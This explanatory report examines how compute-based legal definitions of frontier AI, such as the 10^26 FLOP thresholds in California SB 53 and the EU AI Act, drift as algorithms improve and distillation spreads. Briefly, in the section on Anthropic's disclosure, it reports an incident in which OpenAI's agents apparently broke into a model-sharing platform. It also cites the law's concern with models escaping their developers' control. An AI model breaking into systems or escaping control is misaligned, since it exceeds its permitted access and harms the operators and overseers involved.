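# Why legal definitions of AI systems go out of date as algorithms improve

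## What does a legal definition of AI do, and how does it go out of date?

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) can require the companies that build or use it to test a system for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan, report accidents, or explain a decision that software helped to make. No such law applies to all software, so each defines which systems and companies it covers. Lawmakers have done this in four main ways: by the computing power used to build a system, by what the system can do, by what people use it for, and by the size of the company behind it. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same computing power, so a definition that fit the technology when the law passed can cover the wrong systems two years later.

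If a legal definition sets its threshold in the wrong place, a good rule can miss companies it should cover. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on September 29, 2025. It was the first US law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, according to the law firm Goodwin in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Under SB 53, a developer that loses control of such a model has 15 days to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services if someone is hurt as a result. This duty applies only to developers that have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. Suppose two companies build equally capable models, but one uses 1.1 × 10^26 operations while the other has a better algorithm and needs only 0.9 × 10^26. If both lose control of their models and people are injured, the first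 company must report it, but the second doesn't have to unless it has trained or plans to train another model above the threshold.

### What the number counts

A model is a long list of numbers, called weights, together with a procedure for using them. In training, a computer runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the gap, and repeats this many times. Each addition or multiplication in this process is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total FLOP a developer uses to produce a model.

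The totals are so large that laws give them as powers of ten. The figure 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros, and 10^25 is a tenth of it. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 of them, and 100,000 such chips would need a little under twelve days. The legal thresholds apply to the total number of operations, but even specialist summaries such as *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, from the law firm ZwillGen, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, mistakenly describe them in operations "per second", which measures speed.

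Training usually happens in stages. A long first run on broad data gives the model general abilities. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. All of these stages change the model's weights. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request, which leaves the weights unchanged. The thresholds don't count the FLOP used for inference, called inference compute.

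*California SB 53* (2025), archived by AGORA, defines a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. It is harder to say how far this covers distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. Computing power that the developer intends to use also counts, so a company can come under the law before its model is finished. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than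 $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

### A model and the system around it

The EU's AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. According to one of its recitals (explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model is an essential part of an AI system but becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A chatbot and the model inside it are therefore separate legal objects, each with its own rules. The European Commission, the EU's executive, applies the same reasoning to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has some form of interface, so the rules for both models and systems apply to it.

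US state law blurs the distinction between AI models and AI systems. SB 53 defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a "machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the AI Act's list of definitions, uses nearly the same words to define an AI *system*.

The distinction can matter in a real dispute. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes the case of Clearview AI, a US company that developed facial recognition using up to three billion images. Regulators argued that the system violated privacy rights. Clearview replied that its algorithm was a neutral tool, separate from its database of embeddings (numerical summaries of faces). The company went on operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Differences in privacy law explain most of that split, as the paper acknowledges,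 so the case is weak evidence that definitions decide outcomes. But Clearview did make the boundary between model and system central to its defence.

Every law that counts training compute counts it only for the model. The count does not rise when a developer later builds things around the model, such as tools, memory or a system of many copies working together.

### Who writes a definition, and who can change it

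A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and usually only the legislature can change it. A regulation is a binding rule that a government agency writes under a power granted by statute. The agency can revise it without a legislative vote, though in the United States it must usually publish a proposal, take public comments and respond to them. This takes several months to several years, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper written while the main federal order on AI was still in force. Guidance is an agency's published account of how it reads the law. It isn't binding and the agency can replace it at will, but companies follow it closely because they can learn from it how the agency plans to enforce the law. The EU calls its AI Act a "regulation", but it functions as a statute because the European Parliament and the Council of the EU passed it.

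Many legal schemes put a general definition in the statute and a more exact one in rules made under it. The paper gives an example from outside AI, a US energy statute whose definition of "small electric motor" leaves some cases open. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined the term by regulation as motors of between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor of more than 1 horsepower was not small. The following year a federal court found the statute ambiguous and upheld the department's reading. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the doctrine that had required courts to defer to such readings, so an agency would probably find the same case harder to win today.

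The AI Act has a similar layer of detail. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model uses phrases such as "significant generality" and sets no numerical threshold. In July 2025 the European Commission added one in guidelines, which count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or, for instance, turn text into images. The guidelines are not binding, as the law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. South Korea went further and left most of the detail to a presidential decree and ministry guidelines. Until these were issued, its AI Basic Act gave little indication of who had to do what, according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

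Earlier drafts of California's SB 53 would have let the Attorney General rewrite the key definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In the final version, the Department of Technology recommends changes each year, and the legislature has to adopt them. The 10^26 figure therefore stays until a new statute changes it.

### Four kinds of boundary

A compute-based definition covers a model when its training compute passes a stated number. SB 53 is the standard example.

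A capability-based definition covers models based on what they can do. The standard can be absolute. For example, one of the two definitions in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, covered models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The standard can also be relative. The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities shown by the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises whenever the best models improve.

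A use-based definition classifies a system by its purpose, regardless of how a developer made it. One example is Colorado's SB 26-189, on automated decision-making technology. In *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (August 2026), the think tank Center for Data Innovation groups it with laws that regulate how people use a system rather than how they build it. The AI Act also has a use-based part, a list of high-risk uses that the European Commission must review every year.

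A definition based on developer size covers a company because of its revenue or spending. Lawmakers rarely rely on size alone. SB 53 uses a compute test to identify frontier developers, then uses size to decide which of them have additional duties. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report and report serious incidents, but only the large ones must also write, publish and follow a full safety framework.

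Most of the laws in the table below mix these kinds.

| Instrument | Status, December 2026 | What triggers coverage | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Applies since August 2, 2025 | High-impact capabilities. The law presumes them above the number, and a developer can rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model. | 10^25 FLOP |
| California SB 53 | In effect since January 1, 2026 | Training compute of a foundation model; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | 10^26 |
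| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Same as California | 10^26 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Same as California | 10^26 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Not in force; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Training compute, as a stopgap until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
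| South Korea, AI Basic Act and decree | In effect since January 22, 2026 | Training compute, state-of-the-art technology and broad potential impact on fundamental rights, all together | 10^26 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Enacted | Use of automated decision-making technology | None |

New York and Illinois copied California's wording almost exactly, including the rule on counting later training and the $500 million threshold. The New York text is in the amending bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, and the Illinois text is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the act on July 6, 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Congress has not enacted a definition. A 2026 executive order from the Trump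 administration set up a voluntary scheme for "frontier models" but contained no compute figure and left the matter to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

The effect of a compute threshold depends on how a law combines it with other conditions. In the European Commission's *Article 51*, passing 10^25 FLOP is enough to raise the presumption, but a model below that figure can also qualify, either on its measured capabilities or because the Commission designates it. These alternatives widen the definition. In California, a foundation model is covered if, and only if, it passes the state's threshold, so one that falls just short is outside the definition.

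South Korea's definition has three conditions, and a model must meet all of them, according to ZwillGen, which narrows the definition. The US International Trade Administration lists them as computing power above 10^26, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. Korean officials believed in January 2026 that no existing model met all three, according to a news report that Slashdot reposted as *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. But the Center for Data Innovation dates the first model above 10^26, xAI's Grok 3, to February 2025. If both accounts are right, the other two conditions probably kept the Korean category empty, though officials may also have counted compute differently.

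### A stand-in for a stand-in

The lawmakers behind these thresholds used training compute as a proxy, a measurable feature that stands for the thing they care about. SB 53, for example, is about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Nobody can directly measure a model's chance of causing such an incident, so the law relies on compute instead. Compute stands for capability, since models generally become more capable with more training, and capability stands for risk.

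The AI Act's drafters knew this. Another recital, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes training compute as one of the "relevant approximations for model capabilities".

Compute is still an attractive choice. When the Department of Technology recommends a new definition, SB 53 requires it to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on all three criteria. A developer can estimate it before training and measure it afterwards. Capabilities and risk are closer to what lawmakers care about, but they are harder to measure. Capabilities generally become clear only after training, and the benchmarks that measure them (standard sets of questions or tasks) are hard to design well. Risk is even harder to measure.

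A compute threshold makes a definition's scope more certain, but the links from compute to capability and from capability to risk can both weaken. Compute becomes a worse proxy for capability when better algorithms produce the same ability from less training, when a small model learns from a large one, or when a developer gets better results from a finished model by running it for longer. The link between capability and risk gets less attention. An ability to find flaws in software, for example, is presumably less dangerous once defenders have used the same ability to find and fix the flaws. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that definitions with several layers of proxies are especially prone to drifting from their purpose. It also points to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people start aiming at it. For example, a developer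 could avoid the California law by halting training at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, without making its model any safer.

### Drift in two directions

A definition goes out of date when its words and purpose stay the same but the systems that fit the words are no longer the ones it was meant to cover. It becomes under-inclusive when it misses systems that lawmakers meant to cover, like the efficient model in the example at the start, and over-inclusive when it includes systems they did not mean to cover.

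The 10^26 FLOP threshold can become too broad and too narrow at the same time. When Executive Order 14110 introduced it in 2023, the most capable models had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP or less, and the threshold was chosen partly because nobody could say what a model above it would be able to do. The research group Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The Center objects that a rule meant for a handful of systems will cover many harmless ones, and that their developers will face paperwork that amounts to a tax. It also objects that the rule will miss efficient and distilled models with the same abilities. Both objections can hold, because a single threshold can exclude a dangerous model trained with little compute while including an ordinary one trained with a lot. Raising or lowering the threshold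 reduces one problem but worsens the other.

Something similar happened with supercomputers in the 1990s, when the United States restricted their export and defined them by how many millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) they could perform. Commercial machines improved so fast that they soon met the definition, and the Clinton administration had to revise the threshold repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. These revisions worked for a while, but they could not help once MTOPS no longer tracked what made a computer strategically important. For several years the controls were, in the paper's words, "ineffective at best".

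Judging whether a definition has drifted also requires knowing its purpose, and SB 53 has two purposes that can conflict. One is to "track the frontier" while sparing smaller companies behind it, and the yearly recommendations are supposed to keep the definition fixed on frontier models. The other is to guard against catastrophe, and the capability needed to cause one does not rise as the frontier advances. Suppose that in a few years the leading developers are training with 10^28 FLOP. Raising the threshold to keep up with them would exempt models trained with 10^26 FLOP, even if some of those could still give expert-level help with a biological weapon. Guarding against that danger would mean leaving the threshold alone, or lowering it as algorithms improved. The legislature recognized at least part of this problem, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier,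 may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

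## How do better algorithms change what a compute threshold catches?

Better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations, so some capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold. Developers also spend more on their largest training runs, which pushes other models above it. Both trends have been fast, though researchers know the speed of the first only roughly.

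Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Researchers usually state its growth as a yearly factor. Growth of 3× a year would mean that a capability that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP last year takes 3 × 10^25 this year.

### Where the savings come from

Much of the gain comes from better training data. Developers once trained models on raw web text, but they now filter that text, adjust the mix of subjects, and add text that other models have written for training. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho suspects that better data explains most of the recent progress, but isn't sure the numbers support this. The largest single savings in compute come when a small model learns from a stronger one, which raises a separate problem of how to count compute.

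Architecture, the arrangement of computations inside a model, also affects how much compute the model needs. The most important change was the move from LSTMs, networks that read text in order and carry a running memory, to transformers, which compare the words in a passage directly with one another. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small versions of both. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of accuracy, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level.

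Developers have also changed how they train models. An early published rule for scaling up a model put too much of the compute into making it larger and too little into training it on more text. A 2022 correction, called Chinchilla scaling after the model in that work, increases both together. More recently, developers have added reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason step by step. In a joint 2025 essay, writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI compared OpenAI's o1-high with GPT-4o, which they believe was its starting point. On a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1-high scored 77%. They guess that the reasoning training took less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's original training run. Some of the gain came from letting o1-high work longer on each question.

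Some improvements save memory or time without reducing the number of operations, so they don't change the count used in the law. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of these innovations with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. The experiments for the original transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a millionth of California's threshold. A law that covers only large training runs therefore does not cover most of the research that makes its threshold less effective.

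### How researchers measure the rate

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and measure how fast that minimum falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025, using Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and a composite of benchmark scores. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median capability level and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average. The trend at each level rests on a handful of models, so one unusual pair can badly distort it. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute. Ho points out that a fivefold reduction every month would be an improvement of 5^12, or more than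 200 million-fold, a year.

A statistical model uses more of the data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, began by putting 179 models on a single scale, using 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed this relation:

C = k × log F + b

In the equation C = k ln F + b, C is a model's capability score, F is its training compute, k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. Across comparisons of different-sized models from the same family, which shared a training recipe, k averaged 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To keep capability fixed as b rises, ln F has to fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, each year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^1.77, or roughly 6, each year.

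The weak point is k, which is estimated from only three families of Meta's models. The first two give reductions of 5× and 4× a year, but the third gives 20×, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. Their full range runs from 1× (no improvement) to 50×.

Gundlach and colleagues ran controlled experiments in which they removed innovations from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the innovations reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Their gains also overlapped. Together, including the switch from LSTMs, they reduced compute by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separate results predicted 21.7. In a later post, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach put progress at about 1.6× a year when the data and model size stay fixed.

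For years the standard estimate of algorithmic progress was 3× a year, from a 2024 paper by Ho and others on models released between 2012 and 2023. That estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it covers only the first stage of training and predates reasoning models, but similar numbers still circulate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post that casts doubt on what such figures measure, lists three well-known estimates with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months.

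| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly reduction in compute | Range | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper by Ho and others (history) | 2012–2023, first stage of training only | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | about 8 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models, leaving out those that learned from a stronger model | 6× | 1× to 50× | 4.6 months |
| MIRI | 2023–2025, including later training | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× (forecast for the next year) | 2 to 3 months |
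| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess in February 2026 for all training compute | 10× | 2× to 50× | 3.6 months |
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6× | not given | 17 to 18 months |

The rows measure somewhat different things. For a law that counts FLOP, the relevant figure is the least compute any developer needs to reach a dangerous ability, whether the savings come from a better network or from cleaner text. Gundlach's 1.6× leaves out gains from data, so for legal purposes it is closer to a lower bound than to a central estimate. MIRI's method fits the legal question better, but it relies on little data and on benchmarks that developers can train towards. All of the estimates are also limited because companies publish little about how much compute they use after the first stage of training, where much of the recent progress has happened.

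### What the rate does to a fixed number

If the compute for a given capability halves every T months, then after t months it is

C(t) = C0 × 2^(−t/T)

where C0 is the requirement at the start. T is also the time in which efficiency doubles. Take a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP at the start, and wait three years, so t is 36. With T at 8 months, the requirement halves four and a half times and falls to about 4 × 10^24. With T at 12 months it falls to 1.3 × 10^25, and with T at 17 months to 2.3 × 10^25.

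The executive order set the 10^26 FLOP threshold in October 2023, a little over three years ago, so these results also describe roughly where it stands now. Developers today can probably build what took 10^26 FLOP then with between a twentieth and a quarter as much compute. The faster estimates in the table imply a much larger drop. At Ho's 10× a year, the requirement falls to 10^23 FLOP after three years, the level at which the European Commission's guidelines start to treat a model as general-purpose.

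The formula is only a rough guide because it treats T as a constant, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest innovations save more compute at larger scale. They attribute 88% of the gains they reconstructed up to 2023 (measured on a logarithmic scale) to two such innovations, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling. If that holds generally, a developer with a small budget benefits less from new algorithms than one with a large budget, and dangerous abilities will reach small training runs later than the formula predicts. But their largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, a hundred million times less than the California threshold, so this is also an extrapolation.

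The formula also ignores differences between companies. Ho concedes that the 2024 paper falsely assumed that every laboratory had equally good algorithms at any given time. One critic calculated that, after correcting for this, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. A regulator's threshold of 10^26 FLOP therefore corresponds to a higher level of ability at an efficient company than at a less efficient one.

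### Larger runs push models over the line

Training runs have grown at least as steadily as algorithms have improved. The compute used to train leading systems has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). At that rate, it grows 64-fold in three years.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is the main attempt to estimate how many models will be covered as a result of this growth. The researchers first projected the largest training run of each future year by multiplying spending on hardware, the computing speed a dollar buys, and the length of the run. They then looked at how other models compare in size with the largest. Since 2010 this distribution has been fairly stable, with a few models near the top and a long tail far below. They adjusted it for the number of models they expect near the top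 and extrapolated how many notable models will be released each year. Finally, they drew that many models at random from the distribution and counted how many were above 10^26 FLOP.

The median projection is that about 10 models will exceed the threshold by 2026 and 80 by 2028. Two other scenarios cover the extremes the researchers consider plausible.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest training cluster in 2030 | Notable new models in 2030 | Above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | Above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
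|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | about 80 | 528 |

Even the conservative scenario ends with dozens of covered models. In the median scenario, a training run of 10^26 FLOP is at the frontier in 2025 but only average in 2030.

The projections include only "notable" models, meaning ones that set records, attract many citations or users, or cost a great deal to train. They count a model and its later refinements once, so DeepSeek's V3 and the reasoning model built from it, R1, are a single entry. A law might count them separately. The researchers lowered their investment figures after a check showed that the original spending would require too much electricity by 2030. They left out algorithmic progress because they found little evidence about how it affects spending. A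 company with better algorithms might train smaller models for the same results, or equally large ones for better results.

OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor GPT-4.5 because it focused on the later stages of training on a smaller model, according to a September 2025 article listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page. GPT-6 "probably won't" repeat this, according to the article's title. The number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations may therefore grow unevenly.

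*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a 2025 paper, forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028.

### A fixed danger and a moving frontier

SB 53 is meant both to guard against catastrophe and to track the leading models, but these aims require its compute threshold to move in opposite directions. To keep catching models that reach a fixed level of danger, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve, following C0 × 2^(−t/T), where C0 is the initial threshold, t is the time elapsed, and T is the time algorithms take to halve the compute needed. The threshold has to rise with the largest training runs if it is to track the leading models.

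A law aimed at a fixed level of danger and a law aimed at leading models soon need very different thresholds. Suppose both thresholds start at 10^26, algorithmic efficiency doubles every 12 months, and the compute used in leading runs doubles every six. After three years, the first law needs a threshold of about 1.3 × 10^25 and the second needs 6.4 × 10^27. These differ by a factor of about 500, and any single threshold between them fails at least one of the aims.

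Lawmakers have already received advice both to raise and to lower compute thresholds. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, with periodic reviews. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has proposed lowering the American threshold from 10^26 to 10^25.

Lowering the threshold has a practical limit. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers a much stricter rule, an international ban on training above a set amount of compute, and concludes that governments would have to keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improved. Eventually a single consumer graphics card might be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and Barnett thinks compute-based rules would then become infeasible. Long before that, a lower threshold would cover too many models that aren't dangerous. By May 2025, according to Epoch AI's count,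 at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, and very few of them could have been dangerous in the sense SB 53 means.

Raising a compute threshold to follow the frontier can be reasonable even when the worry is danger, because new dangerous abilities are likely to appear first in the most advanced models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, suggests that careful work on those models can give society time to understand an ability and build defences before it spreads to cheaper ones. If the defences arrive in time, a rising threshold does little damage. This seems more plausible for software flaws than for biological weapons. A legislature that relies on this argument is assuming that defences will improve fast enough, and neither number in its statute measures whether they do.

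### Anthropic's disclosure

Until recently, outsiders could only guess how far below the thresholds the leading companies were training their models. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took considerably less. He attributed much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms and said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported his remarks in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

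If this is right, the first section's example of an efficient company is no longer hypothetical. Under SB 53, Anthropic is a frontier developer as soon as one of its models passes 10^26 operations, and "most" implies that some have. But the Claude models below that threshold are not frontier models under the law, even when they are among the most capable in the world, so the law's duties for frontier models don't apply to them.

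The statement gives no total for any single model and doesn't explain how the compute was counted. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relayed a clarification from McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. It remains unclear whether Anthropic counts the compute it used to generate training text with other models, or how it treats several releases that share one original run. These choices could determine whether a model near the 10^26 threshold falls above or below it.

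McCandlish did not identify the models either. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong user, replied to backslashN that the wording is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. He thought the models below that threshold likely include Opus 4.5 to 4.8. This is an informed guess from outside the company.

Outside estimates of training compute might have run high because researchers have to infer the figures that developers keep secret. When Epoch AI compiled its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, it looked for models whose benchmark scores matched those of models already known to be that large, and then estimated their compute. This works well if companies are about equally efficient, but if one company has much better algorithms, it overestimates the compute used to train that company's models.

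Anthropic has some interest in this account, since it benefits from a reputation for efficient training. But McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information hurt it competitively, and the company is asking for a lower threshold that it expects would burden it more than most of its rivals. That makes the general claim fairly credible. McCandlish's more specific claim, that relying on 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, is harder to assess. In that incident, OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models in July 2026. McCandlish also said that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data, and 凤凰网's report doesn't explain how the company knows where the OpenAI models fell relative to the threshold.

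The disclosure also casts some doubt on Epoch AI's projected counts, at least for the near term. The projections assume that developers will spend growing budgets on larger training runs, but one leading company has stayed at the frontier while keeping most of its 2026 models below 10^26. Fewer models may therefore have crossed the threshold this year than the median projection implies, which would make over-inclusion less of a concern and under-inclusion more of one.

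On the same day, Jared Kaplan, another Anthropic co-founder, released the company's record of a different measure, pretraining loss, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pretraining loss is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A limit based on loss would keep up with better pretraining automatically, because loss measures the result of that training rather than the compute used. But loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, which Kaplan counts as a drawback.

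### The case for compute as a first filter

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) asked whether bigger models are always better, and whether there is a point at which more compute changes a model's risks. Performance can change suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes this case, but notes that performance on other tasks jumped at other amounts of compute, and that some researchers think the jumps result from how people score the tests. This evidence doesn't support choosing 10^26 FLOP in particular as a threshold.

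Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that the number is crude. They argue that a developer can estimate its training compute before training starts, when a government still has time to ask for precautions. They also argue that a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies without anyone having to examine them, because that much compute costs many millions of dollars.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay from autumn 2024, sets out a two-stage scheme. Companies test every model above the compute threshold for dangerous abilities, and the government restricts a model only if the tests find any. The essay's best argument is that dropping the threshold and judging each model on its measured abilities would require expensive tests on every new model, including thousands that obviously pose no risk, and that start-ups would suffer most.

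Using compute only to decide which models get tested is a good answer to over-inclusion. If 200 models pass 10^26 in 2030 and most are harmless, testing will show that, and the downside is some unnecessary testing. It doesn't answer under-inclusion, because a model below the threshold never gets tested. The essay assumes that the most capable language models have consistently been those with the most training compute. Anthropic's disclosure weakens that premise but doesn't overturn it, because the company's biggest models may still be its best. The disclosure more clearly undermines the choice of 10^26 as the cut-off. The argument for a filter supports having some threshold, and a lower one would work as well or better.

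How well the defence applies also depends on the statute. In the EU, developers can rebut the presumption that applies to models above the threshold, and the Commission can designate models below it, so errors in either direction can be corrected. California's threshold has no such remedy.

Compute is easy for the developer to check but harder for regulators to verify. Ansari notes that the EU, and the United States under the 2023 order, relied on figures that companies reported themselves and had no independent technical means of verifying them. Cloud providers hold billing records that show how many chips a customer used and for how long. Ansari rates these as usable for monitoring now, but they don't cover companies that own their data centres. Regulators and developers also lack an agreed standard for what to count. Most published estimates of training compute have covered only the final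 pre-training run, while the AI Act's count also includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data.

The law journal article concludes that a threshold should trigger further scrutiny and come with a mechanism for updating it. Regular updates would deal with much of the drift this section has measured, since a regulator who knew T even roughly could adjust the number every year or two. The writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI agree that this would be enough if better pre-training were the only change, but they doubt it is the only change. When the EU drafted its act, pre-training made up 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, but developers now get much of their progress from other stages and other models, some of which the legal compute counts leave out.

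## Do compute thresholds count distillation and fine-tuning?

Most laws with a compute threshold count the compute used for fine-tuning, at least when a developer fine-tunes its own model. For distillation, they generally count only the compute that trained the small model, not the compute that trained the large model it learned from, which is usually far greater. A distilled model can therefore fall well below the threshold even when much of its ability comes from a training run that exceeded it.

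### How a small model learns from a large one

Distillation uses a trained model, the teacher, to train a smaller one, the student. The teacher is usually large, and the student may start from random weights or from an earlier model. The developer collects the teacher's responses to many prompts, then trains the student on the same prompts, adjusting its weights until its responses resemble the teacher's.

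A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each one, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If a text begins "The capital of Australia is", ordinary training text gives the student model one continuation, "Canberra". The teacher model's logits also include a much higher score for "Sydney", a plausible mistake, than for "Tuesday", so the student learns more from each example and needs fewer of them. An outside customer usually receives only the teacher's finished text, but can still train a student on it. Engineers often call this training on synthetic data and use "distillation" only for training on logits. New York's legislators used "distillation" for both.

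Distillation can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early model distilled from the language model BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters (adjustable weights), according to the joint essay by Google DeepMind and Epoch AI writers. Training it took 3% of the compute used to train BERT. That 3% doesn't include training BERT itself, which had to exist before DistilBERT could copy it.

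*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that reusing a model can cut compute by up to about tenfold. The paper cites Orca, which learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4 and took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute, and TinyBERT, which is 7.5 times smaller than BERT, but these figures don't show that the smaller models perform as well as their teachers. The paper's best like-for-like comparison uses data from MiniLLM, a 2023 experiment that trained models with and without a teacher. The best distilled models reached the same performance with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. All of these models are tiny by 2026 standards, so the saving for frontier models could be larger or smaller.

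### One student, three totals

An invented example shows how much depends on the method of counting. A common rule of thumb for training compute is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A student with 10^11 parameters that trains on 10^13 tokens therefore uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

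Suppose the teacher has 10^12 parameters and wrote 10^12 tokens, a tenth of the student's training text. Generating text needs only the two forward operations per parameter for each token, so writing those tokens takes 2 × 10^12 × 10^12, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training the teacher took 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

The student model's total is 6 × 10^24 operations if the law counts only its own training, 8 × 10^24 if it also counts the compute the teacher model used to generate text for the student, and about 3.1 × 10^26 if it counts the teacher's training as well.

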